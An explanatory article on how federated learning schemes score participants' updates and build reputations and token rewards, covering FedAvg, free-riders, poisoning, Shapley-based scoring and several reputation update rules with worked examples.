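# Reputation and token rewards in federated learning: how they penalise bad updates, and how well they hold up

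## What are reputation and token schemes meant to fix in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many devices or organisations hold, without collecting the data in one place. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2016, and an early use was next-word prediction on phone keyboards. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). This keeps the data private, but whoever combines the updates cannot see how participants produced them. Some updates come from poor data, some from participants that did no training, and some from attackers.

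Reputation and token schemes try to deter bad updates through incentives. They give each update a contribution score, which estimates how much it helped the shared model. A participant's reputation is the running record of its scores, and it determines whether the participant can take part, how much its updates count and how many tokens it earns or loses. Robust aggregation, the main alternative, limits the effect of outlying updates without rewarding participants.

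### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the procedure that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, laid down, a central server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model. Each of them trains it for one or more passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce the error on small batches of examples, and returns the result. The server then combines what it has received, a step called aggregation, and the next round starts from the combined model. The standard aggregation rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

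$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of participants selected in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n_{S_t}$ is the total across the selected participants. (McMahan and colleagues write the sum over all participants, but when only some take part, the sum must include only those for the weights to add up to one.) Averaging the returned models gives the same result as adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model, so papers use "sending models" and "sending updates" more or less interchangeably.

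FedAvg does not check how many examples a participant holds or whether the values it returns came from training. Suppose three participants hold 600, 300 and 100 examples and return the values 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0 for some parameter. FedAvg weights them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an average of 1.26. If the third participant claims 2,100 examples instead of 100, its weight rises to 0.7 and the average rises to 2.42. McMahan and colleagues named corrupted updates among the practical problems they left out of scope.

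The omission probably matters least where one company controls the software on every device. It matters more when strangers take part, and more still when they expect payment. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that an organisation may hold valuable data but have no use for the finished model, in which case it will join only if compensated. Taking part uses computing power and bandwidth and carries some privacy risk. But payment also attracts people who want only the payment. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) pointed out in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* that a participant with no data then has a reason to fabricate updates.

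### Training without a central server

The server can fail and halt the training, and Witt and colleagues add that it can exclude participants or withhold their payments. Decentralised federated learning removes the server. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) divides the designs into those that replace the server with a blockchain and those in which participants exchange updates directly.

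A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. They add entries in blocks, each containing a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the previous block, so a change to an old entry shows up as a mismatch. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that automatically applies fixed rules, such as paying a participant once its update passes a check. A token is a unit of digital currency or credit that the ledger tracks and a smart contract can transfer.

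Tokens can also serve as a deposit. On the Ethereum blockchain, the computers that propose new blocks put up a stake of tokens and can lose it if they break the rules. Some federated learning schemes apply this penalty, known as slashing, to bad updates.

In blockchain-based federated learning, a participant trains as before, then signs and broadcasts its update. Other computers on the network check the update, often against a public test set, and write the accepted updates and their aggregate into a block. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*, distinguish systems in which every participant can help run the blockchain from systems that leave it to a few well-equipped machines, such as roadside stations in a network of vehicles. They also separate permissionless blockchains, which anyone may join, from permissioned ones, where an organisation admits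 the members. This second distinction matters for reputation because a participant with a bad record may be able to rejoin an open network under a new name.

Many computers must store and repeat whatever a smart contract does, which works for small payments but is poorly suited to models with millions of parameters. Some designs therefore keep the model elsewhere and put only hashes, scores and payments on the blockchain. Witt and colleagues, citing their own 2022 review of the field, judged that no blockchain-based framework was ready for production. Gabrielli and colleagues would add a blockchain only where a system needs something, such as an audit trail or automatic payment of rewards, that lighter tools cannot provide.

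Direct exchange, or gossip, has no common ledger. Participant $i$ averages its own model with those of its neighbours in the network:

$$\theta_i^{t} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i^{+}} w_{ij}\, z_j^{t}$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i^{+}$ is the participant together with its neighbours, $z_j^{t}$ is the model that $j$ has just trained, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one. There is no single shared model at any moment, only many copies that repeated averaging pulls together, provided the network stays connected. If the participants form a line and one in the middle drops out, the two halves train apart until it returns. Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*, note that most gossip methods assume well-behaved participants and keep no system-wide record of where an update came from. A reputation in such a network has to start from what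 each participant has seen of its own neighbours.

### Kinds of bad update

The mildest case is an honest update of low quality. The participant follows the procedure, but its data are scarce, mislabelled or irrelevant, or its device completes only part of the work. It may still make sense for a scheme to give such an update less weight, but confiscating a deposit over it is harder to justify.

A free-rider submits worthless or copied updates to collect the rewards or the finished model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes free-riders that lack data and computing power from those that have both but choose not to use them. The simplest method is to return the received model unchanged, which amounts to an update of zero. Under FedAvg, if free-riders who do this claim a quarter of all the data, the shared model moves only three quarters as far in that round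 as the honest participants alone would have moved it. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training still converges on average to the model the honest participants would have reached, with random variation that grows with the amount of data the free-riders claim.

A server can easily spot a returned model that has not changed, so free-riders disguise it by adding random noise. Others subtract one earlier version of the shared model from the next and submit the difference, which resembles a real update because it is the average of real updates from a previous round. On a blockchain, every submission is public, and Witt and colleagues warn that a participant could also wait for others to report and then copy them. To prevent this, their design has participants submit a hash of their answer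 first and reveal the answer later.

Poisoning is deliberate damage by a participant, who either corrupts its own training data or alters its update before sending it. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version with 100 participants on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attackers relabelled every digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0, and then trained as usual. Plain FedAvg still classified 95.3% of test images correctly when 30% of participants did this, but only 43.5% when half did. Averaging can apparently tolerate a sizeable minority of crude attackers, but accuracy drops sharply when there are more.

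Other attackers want the model to keep working. They plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger they chose, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. Taherpour and Wang point out that such a model can keep its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A backdoored update may therefore get a full score from any scheme that scores updates by their effect on accuracy.

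Finally, a participant may want only the payout and not care whether the model improves or fails. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) describes free-riders that scale up their submitted weights to look more influential and claim a larger share of the reward. Such participants exploit the scoring rule, so the methods that work depend on the rule. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) includes a sample smart contract that credits one ether, Ethereum's currency, for each update hash that nobody has submitted before. The contract never examines the update behind the hash, so a participant could send random strings and be paid for each of them. A working system would need to test the quality of the update before paying, and devising that test is most of the difficulty.

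### Why honest updates can look bad

Comparing updates with one another and distrusting the outliers works well when all participants hold similar data, but in federated learning their data usually differ. A phone's data reflect one user, and a hospital's data reflect its patients. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. McMahan and colleagues define non-IID data as the case where the error a participant measures on its own data may be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the error over everyone's data.

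In their experiments, they split the MNIST digits among 100 participants in two ways. They either shuffled the images, so that everyone received a similar mixture, or sorted them by digit, so that most participants received only two of the ten digits. With the same network and training settings, FedAvg reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the shuffled data and 229 on the sorted data. Every participant was honest in both cases. A participant that has seen only 1s and 7s moves the parameters towards telling those two apart, while a participant with other digits moves them in a different direction, so the two updates partly cancel.

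An honest update can look as unusual as a hostile one. The system of Taherpour and Wang, for example, rejects updates that are stale, abnormally large or inconsistent in direction with the others. These are sensible signs of trouble, but a clinic might well send an update that points in an unusual direction because its patients have a rare disease, and the shared model may have no other source of information about that disease. Fraboni and colleagues observe that defences based on outlier detection are also generally unsuited to catching free-riders, who take care not to disturb the training. A copied or nearly unchanged model is close to the average, so a score that rewards closeness to the average could rank the free-rider above the clinic.

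### Which participants respond to incentives

Rewards and penalties work only on participants that care about them. The usual terms for this distinction come from research on distributed computing. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) sorts the computers in a shared system into three classes. Altruistic ones follow the protocol even when it does not benefit them. Rational ones depart from it if and only if doing so increases their net benefit. Byzantine ones may depart from it in any way and for any reason, such as a fault, a takeover by someone else, or an owner who values harm to the system.

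The line between rational and Byzantine participants depends partly on what the designer knows. A company that poisons a rival's model to profit from the rival's failure is rational in the ordinary sense, because it weighs gains against losses. Aiyer and colleagues would still count it as Byzantine, because some of its gains come from outside the scheme and the designer's calculation leaves them out. They also count colluding participants as Byzantine. A large enough penalty might in principle deter the company, but no penalty deters a participant that will send anything regardless of the penalty, or a faulty device that cannot detect its own fault.

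Papers on incentives do not always keep these cases apart. Commey and colleagues designed a scheme in which the server tests each update on 200 clean examples and pays 10 units only if the error is low enough. Participation costs 2 units, so an honest participant gains 8 and a rejected poisoner loses 2. From this they proved that poisoning is never worthwhile for a rational participant, but they counted only the payment and the participation cost in its payoff. Their experiments then used attackers that poisoned every round regardless of their losses, which is Byzantine behaviour. The model still had 96.7% accuracy on MNIST when half the participants were attackers, because the server left updates that failed the test out of the average. The experiment is good evidence that the filter works but little evidence that the payments deter poisoning, since the simulated attackers could not change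 their behaviour in response to losses.

A scheme therefore needs a way to exclude or outweigh Byzantine participants, and it can tolerate only a limited number of them. The guarantees of Aiyer and colleagues hold for a system of $n$ computers only if at most $(n-2)/3$ of them are Byzantine. The guarantees also rely on a trusted authority that admits each member under a single identity. An open blockchain has no such authority, so one actor can pose as many participants (a Sybil attack).

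### From score to reputation to payment

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe a set of layers that turn ordinary federated learning into an incentive scheme. One evaluates contributions, one converts the evaluation into a reward, one distributes the payment, and one records trust and reputation for later rounds. Each round's evaluation score determines the payment and feeds into the reputation, which helps determine who trains in the next round and with what weight.

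An error in scoring an early update can therefore affect later rounds. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe a smart contract that divides 100 tokens among the participants whose updates improve accuracy by at least 2% on a validation set, a collection of examples held back for testing. Suppose the set has 1,000 examples, 10 of which concern the clinic's rare disease. Even if the clinic's update corrects the model on all 10, accuracy rises by only one percentage point and the clinic receives nothing. If the same result lowers its reputation, the server selects it less often, and it has fewer chances to show that its updates are useful. A free-rider with an inflated score gets more rounds and more tokens.

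Reputation can also determine who checks updates. Cai and colleagues describe BESIFL, a system that keeps separate reputations for training and verification. Participants with a high verification reputation form the pool that checks and aggregates everyone else's updates. If someone's verification reputation is higher than it should be, they go on to influence the scores of others.

Putting the record on a blockchain makes later tampering easy to detect and lets participants check that the payments followed the rules. It does not solve the problems above, and it preserves mistaken scores as securely as correct ones. Taherpour and Wang's system certifies where a model came from but leaves each participant to check separately whether it is safe to use.

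## How is a participant's update scored?

A contribution score is a single number for each participant, calculated from something the scheme can observe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, split the task into three parts. The first is a utility function $v(S)$, which rates what a group $S$ of participants achieves together, for example by the accuracy of a model built from their updates. The second is a rule for dividing the credit, which gives participant $i$ a score $\phi_i$. The third is a set of shortcuts, such as sampling, for speeding up the calculation. The choice of utility function largely determines whom everyone has to trust.

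### Self-reported data size

The cheapest method is to ask the participant how much data it has, as FedAvg already does for its weights:

$$\phi_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples that participant $i$ says it holds. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists schemes that also use a participant's own report of its data quality, its bandwidth or the computing power it will commit. All of these figures come from the participant being scored, and payment gives it a reason to exaggerate. *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning* (Huang, Boucchenak and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that pays for the accuracy a participant reports on its own part of the problem. This version relies on a trusted third party to keep prices uniform, but its designers did not explain who that would be.

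Even an honestly reported record count doesn't measure quality, since a thousand mislabelled images count as much as a thousand correctly labelled ones. One refinement uses the data's volume, which measures how widely the records are spread. If $X$ is the table of a participant's data, with one row per record and one column per feature, its volume is $\sqrt{\det(X^\top X)}$. But copying every record once doubles $X^\top X$ and multiplies the volume by $2^{d/2}$ for $d$ features, which is a factor of 32 with ten features. RobustVolume corrects for this by grouping similar records into cells and capping what repeated records in a cell can add. It still doesn't use labels, so a participant can mislabel everything without changing its score.

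### Tests on held-out data

A server with its own labelled examples can test the updates instead. If $D$ is this validation set and $M_S$ is the model built from group $S$, the usual utility is accuracy:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}[M_S(x)=y]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the prediction is right and zero otherwise. Schemes usually measure the gain over a starting model, so an empty group scores zero. Some use the loss, the error that training minimises, which also changes when the model's confidence shifts but its answers stay the same.

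The simplest rule scores each participant alone, $\phi_i = v(\{i\})$. The 200-example test of Commey and colleagues uses this approach but gives only a pass or fail. The rule does not measure what a participant adds to the others. A small dataset that fills a gap in everyone else's data may produce a poor model by itself but still improve the shared one considerably.

Whoever holds the validation data must be trusted to report the results honestly and to have chosen suitable examples. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, object that such a set may not exist, or may differ from the participants' own data. To measure performance on data with classes of very unequal size, Chen and colleagues prefer the macro F1 score, which rates the predictions for each class separately and then averages the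 ratings, so a clinic's rare disease would count as much as a common one.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

To measure what a participant adds to the others, a server can build the model with and without it. This is the leave-one-out score, where $N$ is the set of all participants:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Leave-one-out takes only $n+1$ models for $n$ participants, but it treats each participant as the last to join. Suppose that A alone adds 20 points of accuracy, B alone adds 20, both together add 30, and C adds nothing to any group. Removing A lowers the total from 30 to 20, so A scores 10. B also scores 10, and C scores 0. A's and B's contributions overlap, and leave-one-out credits neither of them for the shared part. If their data were identical, so that both together added only 20, each would score 0 even though removing both would lose all 20 points. *Knowledge-Free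 Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) also criticises the method for overlooking how participants' data interact.

A participant's Shapley value, a measure Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join. A adds 20 points in the half of the orders where it joins before B and 10 in the half where it joins after, so its Shapley value is 15, as is B's.

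| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant alone | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 30 points that the group actually gained, which is convenient for dividing a fixed pool of tokens. They also give equal scores to participants that add the same amount to every group, and zero to one that never adds anything. As a formula over groups instead of orders, the value is

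$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The four groups A can join are nobody, B, C, and B with C. A adds 20, 10, 20 and 10 points to them respectively, with weights 1, ½, ½ and 1. The weighted sum is 45, and dividing by the three participants gives 15 again.

Scoring this way takes a lot of computation because there are so many groups. Each of the $n$ participants is either in or out of a group, so there are $2^n$ possible groups: 256 for eight participants, about a million for 20, and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. The original method also trains a model from scratch for each group.

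Under both rules, the scores are only as trustworthy as the utility function. If that function is accuracy, the scores depend on trusting whoever holds the validation data, and that holder also needs to see individual updates. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that when encryption hides those updates, participants have to calculate their own leave-one-out scores.

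### Cheaper Shapley values

GTG-Shapley, the method of Liu and colleagues, first removes the retraining. The server keeps the updates from each round and rebuilds the model for any group by adding that group's updates to the current model $M$:

$$M_S = M + \sum_{i\in S}\frac{|D_i|}{|D_S|}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is participant $i$'s update, $|D_i|$ is the size of its dataset, and $|D_S|$ is the total for the group. Participants do no extra work. However, the server cannot see the datasets, so the weights still depend on the sizes that participants report.

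Most of the computing time then goes to testing the rebuilt models, which took about 98.5% of it when Liu and colleagues tried an earlier method with ten participants. Their own method therefore samples joining orders instead of trying all of them. Participants who join early get most of the apparent credit, so the method rotates everyone through the first positions. It stops working through an order once the group performs almost as well as the full set, and it skips a round, scoring everyone zero, if the shared model barely improved. A participant whose data bring only small gains late in training could lose its credit this way.

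With $T$ rounds and $N$ participants, the number of model tests grows at a rate between $T\log N$ and $TN\log N$, depending on how many tests the method can skip. On MNIST, with equal shares of similar data, the method ran 7.4 times faster than the best competitor. Its scores stayed within 0.01 of the exact values in four of five settings. The error was larger when participants held different mixtures of digits, the setting closest to the usual difficulty in federated learning.

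In *FedSV*, Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025) instead draw the joining orders in pairs, each order with its reverse, so that a participant that joins late in one joins early in the other and the errors partly cancel. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) estimates that approximations of this general type need about $n\log^2 n$ model tests, but says that most alternatives requiring less computation lose the Shapley value's fairness guarantees.

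All of these methods score each round separately, although an early update changes the starting point of every later round. *Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to count those later effects. The first term of each training example's score estimates how much a training step on that example immediately lowers the validation loss. The second term follows the resulting change through later rounds, using the curvature of the loss to estimate whether further training amplifies or shrinks it. Over 100 rounds, training with these scores took about twice as long as plain training, but was 4.6 times faster than the quickest of three other Shapley-based methods and 62 times faster than the slowest.

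The faster method requires more trust in participants. In the protocol of Zeng and colleagues, participants calculate the first term themselves and upload it with their updates, and the server has no evident way to check it. The method began as an alternative to self-reporting, but this version partly relies on it.

### Similarity to the aggregate

A server without validation data can still compare each update with the combined one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed:

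$$\phi_i = \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_g) = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_g\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_g\|}$$

Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, scale all updates to the same length, weight them by their senders' reputations, and add them into the aggregate $\Delta_g$. They score each update by its cosine with this sum, which includes the update itself. This takes little enough compute to be used in place of the Shapley value. *Towards Fair Graph Federated Learning via Incentive Mechanisms* (2023) uses the plain cosine to approximate a Shapley value whose utility is also a cosine. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025) compares only the last layer of the network, replaces negative cosines with zero, and multiplies the result by the length of the update, so larger updates earn more.

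Scoring updates by their cosine similarity to the aggregate requires participants to trust the aggregate, and therefore whoever dominates it. If two of three equally weighted participants in a two-parameter model send the update (1, 0) and the third sends (0, 1), the aggregate points along (2, 1). The first two each score 0.89 and the third scores 0.45, whether the third is an attacker or the only clinic with data on a rare disease. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that participants with complementary knowledge are often more valuable than those who repeat what others know.

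Ukaye and colleagues propose a score that avoids the comparison. They take the update to the network's final layer as a matrix $A$ with one row for each class the model can predict, and calculate the eigenvalues of $AA^\top$, scaled so that they add up to one. Writing these as $p_1,\dots,p_C$ for $C$ classes, the score is their entropy:

$$\phi_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j \log p_j$$

An update scores high when it affects many classes evenly. One spread equally over ten classes scores about 2.3, and one confined to two classes scores at most 0.69.

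One test compared how closely cosine and entropy scores tracked the accuracy each participant reached by training alone. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.56 for cosine and from 0.68 to 0.94 for entropy across five uneven ways of dividing the data. The two were much closer on the simpler CIFAR-10, and cosine did slightly better on a set of medical skin images, at 0.88 against 0.82. The CIFAR tests had only five participants each, so any single correlation is weak evidence, but cosine was fairly consistently weak on CIFAR-100.

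A bigger problem is that entropy is compared with accuracy from training alone, which overlooks complementary data. A close match therefore does not prove that entropy finds the participants the group most needs. A clinic whose update concerns a single disease would get a low entropy score. A participant could also get a high score by sending random noise spread evenly over the classes, because it controls the only evidence the server examines.

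### Votes by other participants

Participants can also test one another's updates. In the blockchain design of Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, a small committee sits out each round of training and uses its own data as validation sets. The score of an update is the median of the accuracies that the members measure:

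$$\phi_i = \operatorname{median}_{j\in C}\ \mathrm{acc}_j(M_i)$$

where $C$ is now the committee and $\mathrm{acc}_j(M_i)$ is the accuracy of participant $i$'s model on member $j$'s data. If five members report 81%, 80%, 79%, 20% and 99%, the score is 80%, and the two extreme reports hardly matter. Three colluding members out of five could set the score themselves, so this method trusts a majority of the committee.

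The committee's membership changes every round, which brings in a wider range of data than one fixed validation set. An honest committee can still undervalue unusual data. If three of five members have no cases of the clinic's disease, an update that improves only that diagnosis may not change the median. *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) also uses the median in a more recent design, where servers score one another's models by validation loss and aggregate only the best few. Members cannot serve twice in a row, to make collusion harder.

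Peers can also vote without testing the updates. Huang and colleagues describe FPPDL, in which a participant generates artificial samples that resemble its data. Other participants label the samples with their own models, and the score depends on how well the labels agree. This again favours participants that resemble their peers.

### How the scores compare in tests

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest earlier comparison, with eight participants and five datasets of tabular records, such as census entries and bank customers. They divided the data in two ways, giving participants either different amounts of similar data or different mixtures of labels. Because the true contributions are unknown, they tested each scoring method by removing participants one at a time, starting with the highest scorer, and retesting the model. If the scores are good, accuracy should drop quickly.

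Exact Shapley values did best overall. When participants differed only in how much data they had, testing each one alone worked nearly as well. Leave-one-out was only slightly better than removing participants at random in that case, because similar participants can replace one another and removing one changes little. It did moderately well when participants' labels differed.

GTG-Shapley looked weaker here than in its designers' tests. Removing the participants it scored highest lowered accuracy less than removing those with the highest exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rebuilt models, which start from the shared model and may not behave like models a group trained by itself. This result is compatible with the designers' results, because small numerical errors can change the ranking of participants whose true values are close.

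One study tested manipulation by having one participant alter 30% of its data by duplicating records, inventing them, shuffling labels or flipping labels to the opposite value. It measured the relative change in the participant's score, $(\phi_{\text{after}}-\phi_{\text{before}})/|\phi_{\text{before}}|$. With Shapley values based on accuracy, the average change was mostly near zero for duplicated and invented records and tended to be negative for shuffled and flipped labels, so cheating brought little or no gain on average. Scores from testing each participant alone never rose on average. Leave-one-out scores varied widely and often rose.

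Replacing accuracy with cosine similarity as the utility function worked well when all participants were honest, and it cut calculation time from 788–2,340 seconds to 7–21 seconds. It was a poor substitute when two of the eight participants flipped labels in 80% of their data, because the aggregate then pointed in the wrong direction. None of the other measures could replace accuracy in that case either. The comparison covers only two-class problems with few participants, and it predates the entropy and ripple methods, which nobody seems to have tested in the same way.

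### Qualities other than accuracy

A more accurate model may also be less fair or easier to fool. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, keeps the Shapley and leave-one-out rules but replaces accuracy with three other utilities. Writing $M(x)$ for the model's prediction on input $x$, they are:

$$\text{fairness} = 1 - \bigl|\Pr[M(x)=c \mid x\in G] - \Pr[M(x)=c \mid x\notin G]\bigr|$$

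$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \Pr[M(x)\neq M(x+\text{noise})]$$

$$\text{resilience} = 1 - \Pr[M(x)\neq M(x+a) \mid M(x)=y]$$

Fairness compares how often the model predicts an outcome $c$, such as a high income, inside and outside a protected group $G$. Reliability measures whether random noise changes the predictions. Resilience measures whether an attacker can make the model misclassify an input that it had correctly labelled $y$ by adding a small change $a$. None of the three would reveal a backdoor unless the test inputs contained its trigger.

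The experiments used census records, photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 participants. On the photographs, resilience and reliability fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3, while accuracy rose. A participant can therefore earn a good accuracy score for updates that make the model more fragile.

Pejo then compared how participants ranked on accuracy and on the other qualities, and accuracy was apparently a poor guide to who makes a model fair or robust. With 20 participants, all the rank correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.08. With four, they ranged from −0.39 to 0.31, though rankings of four are very noisy. Some of the near-zero results are unsurprising, because half of the experiments gave everyone similar data, which left the order mostly to chance. But the scores seem to measure something beyond noise, because reliability and resilience scores correlated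 at above 0.5 when four participants held different data.

A scheme could reward several qualities at once. Shapley values are additive, so the score for a weighted sum of utilities is the same weighted sum of the separate scores. Someone still has to choose the weights, and whoever holds the test data needs to know who belongs to the protected group, which is often information that federated learning is meant to keep private.

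## How does a reputation build up, and how does it decide who takes part?

A contribution score from one round is weak evidence about a participant, because an honest participant can score badly by chance and a careless one can score well. The rules for combining scores into a reputation differ mainly in how much a new score can change the reputation and how long an old score counts.

### A counter with a ceiling

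Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, used one of the simplest rules, a counter. Their system lets makers of home appliances train a model on customers' data. In each round, verifiers run Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule that adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and accepts the updates with the lowest totals. The customer's reputation $r$ then changes as follows, where $h$ is a threshold:

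$$r \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(r_{\max},\, r+1) & \text{if accepted and } r \ge h \\ r-1 & \text{if rejected and } r \ge h+1 \\ 0 & \text{if rejected and } r = h \\ r+1 & \text{if } r < h \end{cases}$$

In their test, customers start with a reputation of 5, which is also the threshold, and can reach at most 100. Each accepted update earns a reward equal to the sender's reputation. A customer who attacks in the first round drops from 5 to 0, but one who first sends three good updates reaches 8 and loses only one point for attacking in the fourth round.

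The penalty is therefore harshest for newcomers. A customer with the maximum score could alternate good and bad updates without dropping below 99. Below the threshold, the rule adds a point whatever the customer sends, so a customer at 0 is back at 5 after five more bad updates, although none of those updates earns a reward. Multi-Krum also rejects a fixed number of updates per round, so an honest newcomer could lose all its points in a round with no attackers. Zhao and colleagues tested the rule by tracking one customer's points and rewards through four cases. The test confirms that the arithmetic works, but doesn't show that the reputation improves the model or changes anyone's behaviour.

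### Belief, distrust and uncertainty

Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, considered a market in which many task owners hire phones or vehicles to train models. An owner may know nothing about a worker that other owners have hired often. Their method uses subjective logic, a way of reasoning that keeps distrust separate from lack of knowledge. An owner counts a worker's reliable rounds, $\alpha$, and unreliable rounds, $\beta$, and calculates a belief $b$, a distrust $d$ and a reputation $T$:

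$$b = (1-u)\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad d = (1-u)\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad T = b + c\,u$$

The uncertainty $u$ is the probability that a transmission between the two fails, and the constant $c$ sets how much of it counts in the worker's favour. With eight reliable rounds, two unreliable ones, a transmission failure rate of 10% and $c=0.5$, belief is 0.72, distrust is 0.18 and the reputation is 0.77.

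The full version gives recent rounds more weight than old ones, and weights good and bad rounds differently. An owner's opinion counts for more if the owner has dealt with the worker often. Each owner takes a weighted average of the other owners' opinions and combines it with its own, which limits the damage if the others collude. A permissioned blockchain stores the opinions.

Kang and colleagues simulated ten workers on MNIST. Two poisoned their data, four had only some of the digits, and four had good data. In a separate test, a worker behaved well for six tasks and then misbehaved 80% of the time. Its reputation initially fell faster under the full method than under a version without the weights or a simpler scheme based on the balance of good and bad rounds. After 12 rounds, its reputation was falling faster under the simpler scheme.

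Raising the reputation threshold for taking part made the model more accurate. But the simpler scheme produced a better model than the full method at low thresholds and an equally good one above 0.35. Kang and colleagues still prefer the full method because the simpler scheme overlooks a good worker's history after an unintentional mistake. That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but their simulation doesn't measure fairness. The simulation also treats the four workers who have only some of the digits as unreliable, when they may be honest participants with non-IID data.

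### Beta reputation and forgetting

The ratio $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ is the same after one good round as after a hundred. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, had already dealt with this problem for online marketplaces. Their formula comes from the beta distribution, which describes what to believe about an unknown probability after a number of successes and failures. With $p$ positive and $n$ negative results, the expected probability of a good result next time is

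$$r = \frac{p+1}{p+n+2}$$

A newcomer's reputation starts at 0.5. One good result raises it to 0.67, and a hundred raise it to 0.99. Seven good results and one bad one give 0.8. Because behaviour can change, Jøsang and Ismail also multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. *Hire When You Need to* (2023) applied the same idea to auctions for federated learning, counting a round as positive if the participant's model does at least as well as the previous shared one.

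A recent decentralised version comes from Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*. At least three other computers test each update on separate parts of a public validation set, and a majority vote decides whether the result $o$ is 1 or 0. Both counts start at 1, and the forgetting factor $\lambda$ is 0.95:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda\alpha + o, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \lambda\beta + (1-o), \qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

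Each round removes 5% of the old evidence and adds one new result, so the total levels off at 20. From then on, the rule is the same as a moving average, $r \leftarrow 0.95\,r + 0.05\,o$. Until then, a newcomer's reputation moves faster. A failure in the first round lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33, whereas the moving average would lower it only to 0.475.

Jia and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 computers, 200 of which could train. A fifth were unreliable and sent incorrect updates 40% of the time. After about 50 rounds, the two groups' reputations had clearly separated, with honest computers above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The score below 0.40 is puzzling, since under this rule a computer that succeeds 60% of the time should settle near 0.6. Until the groups separated, the system performed about as well as plain FedAvg.

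### Quick removal or tolerance of noise

RFFL, the system of Xu and Lyu that scores updates by their cosine similarity to the aggregate, uses a moving average from the start:

$$r_i^{(t)} = \lambda\, r_i^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda)\cos\!\left(\Delta_g^{(t)}, \Delta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

The server keeps these reputations hidden from the participants. Xu and Lyu set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so each new score contributes 5% of the updated reputation. With $N$ participants, an equal share of the total reputation is $1/N$, and the server permanently removes anyone whose reputation falls below a third of that share.

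If a participant starts with a reputation of $1/N$ and scores zero in every round, its reputation after $k$ rounds is $0.95^k/N$. It has 34% of its starting reputation after 21 rounds and 32% after 22, so the server removes it in round 22.

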